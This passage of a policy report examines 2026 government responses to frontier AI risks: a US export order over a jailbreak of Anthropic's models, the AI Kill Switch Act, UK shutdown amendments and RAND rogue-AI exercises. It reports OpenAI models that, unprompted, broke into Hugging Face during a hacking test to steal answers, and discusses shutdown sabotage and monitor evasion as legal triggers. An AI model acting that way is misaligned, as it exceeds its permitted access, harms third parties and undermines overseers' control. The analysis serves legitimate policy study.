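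Mayer Brown also cites the Remote Access Security Act, a pending bill that would give Commerce power over remote access, as a sign that Congress thinks the department lacks that power now. This is weaker evidence than the department's own advice, because Congress has not passed the bill. But the overall case against the letter is strong, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

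On 18 June two Republican and two Democratic members of the House of Representatives raised a further objection in a letter to Lutnick, reproduced in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the department had followed the notice procedure specific to the section on emerging technologies. They also asked when officials had first raised their concern with Anthropic, and whether the company had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem.

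Anthropic chose to comply with the order and negotiate, but one of its customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn it. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls less than three weeks after imposing them, which gave the courts little time to test the legal theory behind them. No court ruled for or against that theory, so another administration could use it again.

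### How strong was the evidence?

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the jailbreak. Amazon's researchers prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

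Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but outside experts mostly agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask every day. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, led an open letter asking the government to lift the order. Spencer Fane counted more than 80 signatures, and SC Media counted more than 100. The signatories called models of this class "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws.

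The administration's case rested on what Fable 5 could do without its safeguards. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not threaten national security because none reached the level of Mythos. Fable 5 was Mythos with safeguards added, so any flaw in them might give an attacker access to Mythos's full abilities. The worry is reasonable in principle, since a jailbreak that has so far produced only routine results could be the first sign of a worse one. But Anthropic says that the technique exposed no ability specific to Mythos, and that officials offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Nobody has publicly shown that the technique could do more.

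The jailbreak also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which was available only to vetted partners and already had fewer safeguards, so a way around Fable's protections made little difference to it. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, says Lutnick's letter cited fears that military intelligence users in countries such as China or Russia could obtain the models. That concern fits the earlier quarrel over Glasswing's foreign members much better than it fits Amazon's findings. Security officials may already have wanted such an order before the jailbreak provided the occasion for it.

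### The terms of the return

Anthropic flew senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. According to press accounts, officials asked for safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many AI security experts consider that impossible for any current model, and Anthropic warned that such a standard would stop every developer from releasing anything new. By 16 June the talks had reached an impasse.

The government lifted its controls in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes his explanation, which refers to an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models.

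The only change Anthropic had made to the product was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is true of the old safeguards, the government's own testers did not share the alarm that led to the order, and could have said so before 12 June if they had been asked.

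Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) sets out the three commitments in Lutnick's final letter. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for present and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Its own announcement also promised government testers early access, computing power for their research and rapid warnings about serious jailbreaks. Commerce "reserves the right" to bring the controls back if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. The letter contains no criteria for doing so and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

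Officials and Anthropic settled the start and end of the shutdown without involving customers, and neither the commitment nor the letter includes a promise to warn users next time. Warning customers might be impossible in the first hours of a real attack, but silence is harder to justify here because the talks lasted more than two weeks, and businesses that had built products on Fable 5 could not tell whether to wait or switch to a rival.

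### OpenAI's release and the Hugging Face intrusion

The government treated OpenAI less harshly. OpenAI showed officials its next model, GPT-5.6, before launch, and on 26 June released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI had planned a general release and was limiting it at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) cites an 8 July report that the administration had approved a broad launch.

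The next day, two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the unreleased prototype, began breaking into Hugging Face. They were taking a cybersecurity test and, without being told to, attacked the company because they had identified it as a likely place to find the answers. Hugging Face began to contain the intrusion before it learned who was responsible.

There is no public sign that the federal government ordered OpenAI to do anything in response. Spencer Fane's review of the summer describes pressure from senators but no order. OpenAI could have received a private "is informed" letter, but it announced none, whereas Anthropic announced its letter within hours.

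| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 launch | Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| What prompted concern | A jailbreak found by researchers | Officials' preview of the model | A break-in by OpenAI's models |
| Publicly known victim | None | None | Hugging Face |
| Federal response | Binding order with criminal penalties | Request to limit the launch | No public order |
| Effect on the public | Lost Fable 5 for nearly three weeks | Waited about two weeks | None from any order |

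OpenAI's incident was the more severe of the two but drew the weaker response. Its models had attacked a real company without instructions, whereas Amazon's researchers had shown only that a model might help an attacker. There were some good reasons for restraint. The intrusion had ended before OpenAI admitted responsibility, and the company shut down the prototype itself. An export order would also have been a strange remedy, since it would have cut off foreign customers, who had nothing to do with the test.

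Still, the government could have demanded records under the Defense Production Act or publicly asked OpenAI to suspend similar tests until it understood the failure. In June it used export controls, which worked on public access to a model, against a danger arising from such access. The more serious event took place inside a company's own test system, where export controls were of little use.

### The secret framework

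The executive order's 60-day deadline for designing a framework fell on Saturday 1 August. Spencer Fane considers it missed, because no framework had appeared. But Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes a White House official who said on 3 August that the framework "was complete by the deadline". The order required agencies to design a framework but not to publish it, so the official may be right, though nobody outside the process could check.

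On the same day, five senators (Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly) wrote to the administration. Spencer Fane calls their letter bipartisan, though all five are Democrats. They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days on what standards determine whether a model is dangerous enough to restrict, which laws the government would use, which agency decides, and how a company can challenge the decision. They also asked how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability. Their main complaint was that "ad hoc and unpredictable" restrictions would push customers towards Chinese open-weight models.

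Officials briefed selected companies on 4 August and declined to publish the document. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the document covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state of the art". It does not cover open models, so an American company's closed model may be delayed when a comparable open model is not.

Keeping the review rules secret favours the companies that have been briefed on them. Semafor reported industry concern that firms without a briefing might stay out of the reviews because they knew too little about them. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) found that the large companies had read the rules, while open-source developers largely had not. Critics on both sides of the regulation debate objected. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter federal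 rules, said the rulebook could not protect the public if only technology companies knew its contents (Fortune, 2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours lighter regulation, expected something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policy.

The government has a fair reason to keep its hacking tests classified, because developers could train their models to pass a published test and adversaries could learn from it what to look for. Officials could still publish the procedure, including the time limits, who makes the decision and how to appeal, without revealing any test questions.

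### Release by permission

By the autumn, several observers were calling the arrangement a de facto licensing system. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) wrote on 13 October that the framework was still unpublished and that outsiders did not know which models it covered or who had access to it. His analysis for the Center for American Progress treats the handling of GPT-5.6 as the typical process. In that process, a developer shows the government its model and launch plan. Officials may ask it to begin with a short list of partners, and the developer waits for their approval before releasing the model to everyone else.

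OpenAI could legally have refused the government's request, but two weeks earlier Anthropic had lost its best models overnight. "Companies will not screw with the White House," a person familiar with the June order told Axios. Conner's think tank politically opposes the administration, but its conclusion does not depend on distrust of this president. The think tank accepts that the executive may sometimes need to restrict a model temporarily, and asks Congress to grant that power subject to public disclosure and court review.

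"Licensing" is still a loose description, because a real licensing system normally publishes its criteria and lets applicants appeal against a refusal. A developer facing an informal request has no published criteria to rely on and no way to appeal, so the request can be harder to resist than a licensing decision even though it is formally weaker.

The GPT-5.6 launch weakens one explanation of the government's actions in June, that it was interested only in punishing Anthropic. OpenAI had better relations with the White House and still had to wait. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concluded from the delay that Anthropic was not the only company to get special treatment. But the government treated the two companies differently. OpenAI got a request before its launch and could plan around it, while Anthropic got an order three days after its launch. A source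 close to Anthropic says the company had told the government about the release date several times and heard no objection.

In December the administration was still relying on agreements with companies. Officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December to discuss an AI accord the companies had signed, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they must have minimum standards for internal controls, and each will aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance. The controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which is what went wrong at OpenAI in July. Unlike the June order, they apply to unreleased models.

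## What new shutdown powers have lawmakers proposed?

The December accord is voluntary, and the June order against Anthropic relied on an export law. Since May 2026, lawmakers in Washington and London have proposed shutdown powers specifically for AI, but none had become law by 5 December. The most detailed proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in July.

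### Who the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would amend the Homeland Security Act of 2002. It would cover companies that offer outsiders access to an AI system, through a hosted service or something similar, if the system took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop at US market prices for cloud computing. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt.

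The revenue test leaves some gaps. A start-up with a dangerous first model would be exempt until the year after its sales reached $500 million. An established company could argue that only revenue from the model in question counts. Fable 5, for example, went on sale in June 2026, so it had earned nothing in 2025. A court would probably count revenue from all of a company's large models, since otherwise every new model would start out exempt, but the text is unclear. A developer that publishes its weights and runs no service of its own would probably fall outside the bill too.

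The secretary of homeland security could close some of these gaps, because the bill requires the secretary to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The secretary would have to consider the burden on small businesses, the need to cover work that advances hacking or weapons capabilities, and how a developer releases its weights.

Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that, under the bill, the company would carry out any order itself and officials would have no direct access to its servers. The department, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, would require each company to maintain the ability to stop running a model, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. Those rules would be due within 90 days of enactment, but the agency would have 180 days to publish voluntary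 standards on how to shut a model down, so companies might have to build these capabilities before the guidance is available.

### What would trigger an order

The secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Any of these events would count, as long as it happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing":

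- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill calls this a loss-of-control scenario, and its examples include a model changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

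Officials can therefore order a shutdown only after an incident. This is a smaller problem with a runaway model, because resisting a shutdown instruction triggers the power even if nobody is hurt. But the delay could be deadly when people misuse a model. Suppose a company learns that its public model gives working instructions for making a pathogen. The model has hidden nothing and has no goal of its own, so officials could not order a shutdown until an attack had killed ten people or done $100 million of damage. Even then, they would have to show that the model's help to the attackers was conduct its developer did not intend.

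The bill's power to issue orders requires an actual incident, but some supporters describe a wider power. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu quotes Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, as saying the government could act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill uses the phrase "credible risk" only in the passage about the graded measures that companies should be able to take.

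Lieu's office also says the bill addresses the problems behind the June shutdown, when the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Based on the public facts, the bill would not have authorised that order, because Fable 5 had caused no deaths and pursued no goal of its own, and Amazon's researchers had found the jailbreak by testing the model. An administration that wanted to shut down a model over a similar jailbreak would still need the export law.

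### Orders, appeals and fines

An order would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The company would have to carry it out, preserve the model's weights and activity records, and tell users about it as far as practicable. Anthropic's customers were not warned in June. The department would check compliance through audits, activity data or on-site inspections. The secretary would have to report to Congress on the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and no expiry date for the order.

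A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to reply, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order. The bill does not make the company wait for the secretary's answer before going to court. It also does not specify whether the court could suspend the order while it considered the case.

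The department could fine a company $2 million a day for breaking the bill's general rules and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company that earns $500 million a year from its models takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the larger fine would be ruinous. A company that earns $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day and might choose to pay the fine and stay online. The department could impose fines only after notice and a hearing, which makes them a slow way to force a shutdown. It could instead refer the case to the attorney general, who could ask a court to order compliance. Executives have more to fear from the prison terms in export-control law.

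The reporting deadline is a bigger weakness. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, five times as long as New York allows. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute calls it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law immediately to solve a cyber intrusion. The deadline supports his view, because the department cannot act on an incident it has not heard about. Thierer also worries that companies would meet the federal minimum and stop competing on safety. This objection is less convincing, because the bill's minimum is an off switch, and a company that has one still has plenty of reasons to make its models safer than a rival's.

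### Would it have covered the Hugging Face intrusion?

Lieu's office cites the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models as a reason for the bill. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) questions whether the bill would cover an incident that began in internal testing.

The exclusion for testing is the most serious obstacle. OpenAI said in a statement, quoted in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, that the incident "occurred during an internal evaluation which prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation". If that evaluation was structured testing, the exclusion might cover everything the models did during it. Officials could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the models had left that environment by the time they reached Hugging Face's servers.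 But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define, so OpenAI's lawyers could admit that the controls had failed and still argue that the test was running.

Some exclusion of this kind is necessary because developers try to provoke bad behaviour in tests, for example to find out whether a model will resist being switched off. Without an exclusion, they would have to report it to the government as an incident each time they succeeded, and the most thorough testers would file the most reports. The drafters could keep this protection and still cover the July intrusion by excluding only behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

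Even without the exclusion, officials would need to fit the intrusion into one of the bill's categories. Nobody has reported deaths or damage close to $100 million, so the most likely category is loss of control. According to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026), OpenAI said the models had exceeded the intended scope of the evaluation. Thierer argues that the system "was directed to do something, and then did it". Both descriptions are partly right, because OpenAI wanted the models to solve hacking problems but did not want them to steal the answers from another company. The bill's definition of loss of control depends on whether the goals were unintended, and a court might decide that the models had pursued the intended goal by an unintended method.

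It is also unclear whether the bill covers the unreleased prototype that drove the intrusion. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as limited to systems that a company offers to third parties, and Lieu's office says it targets cases in which "a deployed AI model goes rogue". But the bill defines a covered technology only by the cost of the computing power, and OpenAI would probably count as a covered company because of its public products. On that reading, the prototype would be covered if it cost enough to develop. A government lawyer could make this argument, but officials would not want to make it for the first time during a crisis.

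Orders under the bill would be even harder to apply to training, because the bill's list of actions does not mention it. The bill says an order "may include" the listed actions, so officials could argue that it may also include others, such as halting a training run. After the Supreme Court's tariff ruling, that phrase would be a weak basis for such a large power.

An order would probably have come too late to stop the intrusion. If OpenAI learned of its models' role on the weekend of 18 and 19 July, its report would have been due at the start of August, about three weeks after the intrusion ended. OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July, sooner than the bill would have required. An order could still have helped after that date by making the company preserve the evidence and keep the models offline until inspectors had checked them.

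### The British amendments

Two months earlier, in May, the British Labour MP Alex Sobel had proposed a shutdown power in an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill on protecting essential services from hackers. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that 11 other MPs supported the amendment but the government did not. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, backed the amendment and later the AI Kill Switch Act.

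Sobel's amendment, published by the UK Parliament as *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, would let ministers make regulations giving the secretary of state "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system running in one. The secretary of state would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a compromise of important computer systems, and that the compromise posed a "catastrophic risk". The amendment defines this as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe and large-scale harm to human life.

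British ministers could therefore act only after a security or operational failure, but they would not have to wait for deaths or calculate the damage. The power would also apply to people who use AI to attack a network, whom the AI Kill Switch Act barely covers. It would not apply to the pathogen example, because a model that gives out a dangerous recipe has not compromised any computer system.

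An order to a data centre suits a country that depends on foreign models, because it works regardless of the developer's nationality or revenue. But a data centre may serve many customers, and closing it would cut off all of them.

The amendment would require more preparation than the American bill. Data centre operators would have to install the equipment needed to obey an order, set up secure channels for receiving one, and hold regular emergency exercises. Failing to do so would be a criminal offence. After a shutdown, an operator would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a working switch but no exercises, and it sets no conditions for turning a model back on.

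The secretary of state would have to explain the order in a report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each House. If officials suspected an operator of breaking the rules, they could themselves close the premises or turn off the systems. The operator could then ask the High Court to cancel or change the requirements or to award compensation. The amendment provides this route only for enforcement action, so an operator contesting the original shutdown order would need an ordinary judicial review.

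Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, argued that the power would also help if someone were developing superintelligent AI on British soil. The amendment's wording does not support this. The emergency must come from an AI system "used or deployed" by a data centre, which the amendment defines as available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services. If OpenAI had been testing its secret prototype in a British data centre in July, Sobel's power would not have covered it, because the prototype was not available to either group.

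### The government's answer

The House of Commons had not considered Sobel's amendment by 3 June, and the bill went to the House of Lords without it. In early September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, tabled his own version, which would also have allowed the emergency shutdown of AI systems and data centres. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) quotes his argument that the government lacks a "clear statutory power to direct an emergency shutdown". Ministers do have a general power to make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act, but they would have to write them during the crisis, and the regulations could not make up for equipment that had not been installed or drills that had not been held.

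The government rejected the idea later that month. A spokesperson said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", and that blocking models in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. This is true of models that run abroad, but the amendments were mainly about data centres in Britain, and the spokesperson did not explain why the government could not shut those down. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports a different criticism from industry, that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology.

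Ministers were already seeking a different power over suppliers. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026), dated 4 September, contains government amendments on "vendor-related directions", which would let a minister order an organisation that provides an essential service to stop using a supplier's product if the product posed a risk to national security, even if the supplier was abroad. The government could make a power company stop using a suspect AI model in its control room, for example, while the rest of the country went on using it. The minister could also forbid the organisation to reveal that the direction existed.

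On 12 October, the government announced that ministers would explore strengthening the bill against AI risks and look at ways to report near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). A week later they tabled a new clause. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the clause is meant to help understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with further regulations and consultation to follow.

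*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) is more critical of the clause, which would let the government inspect AI companies, test their systems, make developers test their own models, and sanction those that refuse. It could cover a foreign developer as a "critical supplier" if a British energy company or data centre relied on its model. Smith objects that ministers introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, which left about one day for scrutiny. This objection is strong because the clause would give the government such broad discretion.

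Smith also warns that regulation could delay British access to new models. Research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Smith cites, found that developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the European Union, compared with the United States. These figures predate the clause, so they cannot measure its effect.

The October clause could help officials find a dangerous model before it causes an incident, which the kill-switch proposals are not designed to do. But neither Smith nor Telecompaper says the clause includes a power to shut a model down. Some peers had wanted inspection powers as well as a switch. Mondaq's *Cyber And AI Regulation In The UK* describes three amendments by Lord Tarassenko, prompted partly by the Hugging Face intrusion. They would put the government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, on a statutory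 footing.

The bill's ordinary reporting rules may matter as much as the AI clause. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), regulated organisations, including data centre operators, would have to send a first notice within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. They would have to report significant security breaches even if nothing had yet stopped working. Under rules like these, officials would hear about an attack like the one on Hugging Face in time to act, if the victim was a regulated organisation.

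### A ban in advance

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas want to restrict AI before any incident occurs. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligence, which usually means AI that outperforms people at virtually every intellectual task, and systems with certain precursor traits. It would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department for the technology.

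The proposed ban is ordinary legislation rather than an emergency power. Unlike the kill-switch proposals, which depend on what a system has done, it would apply based on what a system is or could become. It would therefore cover training and unreleased models, and officials would not have to prove that a model had misbehaved. If the ban had covered OpenAI's prototype, the company could not lawfully have developed the model that later escaped from a test.

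A pause would stop useful research along with dangerous research from its first day, while an emergency power that nobody uses requires little beyond equipment and paperwork. Congress would also have to decide which traits are dangerous before seeing the harm, and an error would affect every developer instead of one. The choice between the two approaches depends largely on how much warning one expects. An incident power may give officials time to act if dangerous models are likely to misbehave in small ways first, but only a rule that applies beforehand would help if the first serious incident could be irreversible.

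Even with a ban, officials would need the power to shut down a system that broke it. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which wants action against superintelligence, called the AI Kill Switch Act "a great step in the right direction" and said more was needed.

### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

| Proposal | Does it require an incident first? | Does it reach unreleased models? | Status on 5 December 2026 |
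|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes | Disputable | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| Sobel's amendment | Yes, but not actual deaths or damage | No | Not law |
| Clement-Jones's amendment | For use in an emergency | Unclear | Rejected by the government, not law |
| British government's October clause | No, for inspection and testing | Unclear | Not law, bill still in Parliament |
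| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No | Yes | In the Senate Commerce Committee |

The British bill is the closest to becoming law. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords are due to take up the Commons' changes on 7 December.

The American bills are much further from becoming law. Lieu told Bloomberg Government on 9 November that Congress could pass the AI Kill Switch Act before its term ends on 3 January. He is also drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, which might give officials some of the early warning that the kill-switch bill lacks. The FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill on transparency, audits and incident reporting, has not become law either, and one of its sponsors proposed changes to it on 19 November.

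*Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the Sanders–Casar bill has not moved since it went to committee in September. Sanders declared AI a national emergency in a Senate speech on 2 December, but this had no legal effect because only the president can make such a declaration. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January will lapse, and Sanders plans to reintroduce this one that month.

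## Could a government order actually halt frontier AI development?

Even if Congress passed one of these bills and an official signed an order under it, someone would still have to switch off the right machines. How hard that is depends mostly on how much the government wants to stop. Officials need only one company's cooperation to take one public model offline, but they need to know about every large training run in the country to halt all frontier development in the United States. For a worldwide halt, they would also need other governments to cooperate.

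### Learning of the incident

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, found that detecting a loss of control relies on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. Models may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. The study found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, so a company's staff could notice worrying behaviour and reasonably disagree about whether to alert anyone.

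China has gone a little further on this point. Zhang and colleagues describe its guidelines for generative AI services, which sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity and recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. Preparation elsewhere is poor. The Future Society (2026), a non-profit reporting on a roundtable in Athens, listed late detection among the main problems, along with response capacity that "exists on paper only".

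### RAND's crisis exercises

RAND has also simulated a crisis with people who might have to manage a real one. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise, beginning in spring 2025. Participants played the president's senior national security advisers. In the first half, they learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

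Fifty people took part, in groups of 11 to 14. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. Only the last group consisted entirely of officials.

The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter a move against Taiwan, but if a runaway AI had done it, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. Because they could not easily do both, they looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. A temporary order to a few suspect data centres would also make sense in either case, which is a good argument for having the power ready before anyone knows the cause.

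All four groups also wanted to shut down the infected machines and doubted that the government could do it. They did not know which systems were most at risk, whether a coordinated shutdown was possible, or what it would do to the economy. They wanted a detailed plan and thought the United States had not written one. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, similarly criticized the administration's AI Action Plan as a high-level blueprint that left questions about implementation and legal authority unanswered.

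These exercises are better evidence of what officials would ask for than of what would work. The scenario was extreme, and after a week the organisers simply told the players who was responsible. After a much smaller attack in July 2026, the public waited twelve days to learn who was responsible.

### Training, running and refining a model

Barnett and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, graded 35 measures that could help halt dangerous AI work. They gave 15 a high grade for technological readiness, meaning that these face no technical obstacle. Another 12 would take significant effort, and the remaining 8 have no working prototype.

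Training is the easiest activity to stop. A frontier training run uses many chips for weeks or months, so it is hard to overlook. The paper rates highly three measures: capping training compute, inspecting data centres and restricting what happens inside them.

Running a model is harder to control than training one, because each copy needs far fewer chips and may share a building with thousands of harmless programs. Enforcing an order against one model means isolating it from those programs. Software that would do this and controls built into the chips both get low grades. Switching off the whole data centre would be simpler but would cut off its other customers.

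A limit on large training runs may miss post-training. The paper's remedies for this include hardware that can run models but cannot train them efficiently, which it grades medium, and models that nobody can retrain to unlock dangerous abilities, which it grades low. Neither would help in the first week of a crisis, when the simplest method is to lock up the weights and stop the developer's staff from working on them.

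A high grade describes only the technology. Even if inspecting a data centre is technically easy, a government needs inspectors, a list of sites and the right to enter them. Barnett and colleagues want countries to start tracking chips soon, because tracking will get harder the longer they wait.

Rapid growth in computing capacity helps a government that starts recording new chips now. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If that continued for two years, chips installed during those years would provide about nine-tenths of the total, so complete records of new chips would cover most of the world's compute even if nobody traced the old ones.

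Complete records are hard to get, however. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. American policymakers are increasingly interested in ways to verify a chip's location, but Barnett and colleagues give a low grade to location tracking built into the hardware, so for now officials would have to rely on shipping records and visits.

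### Reaching the people who can stop it

Officials would have only a few companies to contact. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Officials who could reach those five and the leading developers at any hour could get a message to most of the industry. The players in RAND's exercises had far more companies to contact, because they wanted to stop robots and control systems made by many different firms, some of them abroad.

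If a developer rents its chips, the government has two ways to stop a training run. The developer's engineers can end it cleanly and save the results, or the cloud company can cut off the chips. A government would normally prefer the engineers, because they know what else depends on the system. It could turn to the cloud company if the developer refuses, or if nobody trusts the developer's systems any more. Officials did not need a cloud company to step in when they gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw two models in June 2026, because Anthropic switched them off itself.

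One of the RAND groups wanted a separate, trusted communication channel because an AI spreading through telecommunications networks might make calls and emails unreliable. This precaution is cheap and would also be useful in an ordinary cyberattack.

None of this helps if the model has already escaped to machines that nobody has identified. Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing it through network addresses and making cloud companies, online banks and job platforms check that their customers are real people, but warn that the search could fail. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what a government might consider once a shutdown order to a company is no longer enough, including a worldwide internet shutdown and a nuclear-scale electromagnetic pulse high in the atmosphere.

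### Keeping other services alive

A halt to training barely affects the public on the first day, because nobody outside the company uses a model that is still in training. But an order to stop running a popular model affects everyone who depends on it. Officials who are unsure of the danger can therefore stop training first, with little immediate disruption, and take longer to decide whether to shut down a model that hospitals or banks use. Stopping training first makes no sense if the deployed model is the danger.

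The players in all four RAND exercises wanted backup systems for essential services such as finance, food and health care. Some players in every group also wanted to keep developing AI for cyberdefence during the crisis. An order could allow for this by exempting named security teams, or by letting a company fall back on an older model. But companies would need to have kept the older model ready, and officials would need a list of the services that rely on the new one, both of which are hard to arrange at short notice.

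### Checking that work has stopped

Customers can confirm within minutes that a public chatbot is offline. Training is less visible, so inspectors would want to compare the company's activity records with the cloud provider's. Both sets of records would have to be wrong for a large run to continue unnoticed. This check is weaker for a company like Google, which owns its chips and would supply both sets.

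Inspectors can verify that a building full of chips is off much more easily than they can verify that it is doing only permitted work. Barnett and colleagues leave open whether a long halt would require a full shutdown or allow permitted work, and note that better verification would let people keep the benefits of safe systems. For a halt of a few days, a government could order a complete stop at the suspect sites and accept the disruption. After a few weeks the disruption would mount, and inspectors would have to get better at telling permitted work from prohibited work.

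### The open-weight problem

The day after the June order against Anthropic, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM 5.2, an open-weight model beyond the administration's reach. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* compares it to a Western model released about four months earlier. Epoch AI also finds an average gap of about four months between the best open-weight and closed models since January 2026 on its general index of ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer gap in hacking. If a dangerous ability first appears in an open-weight model, officials get no head start.

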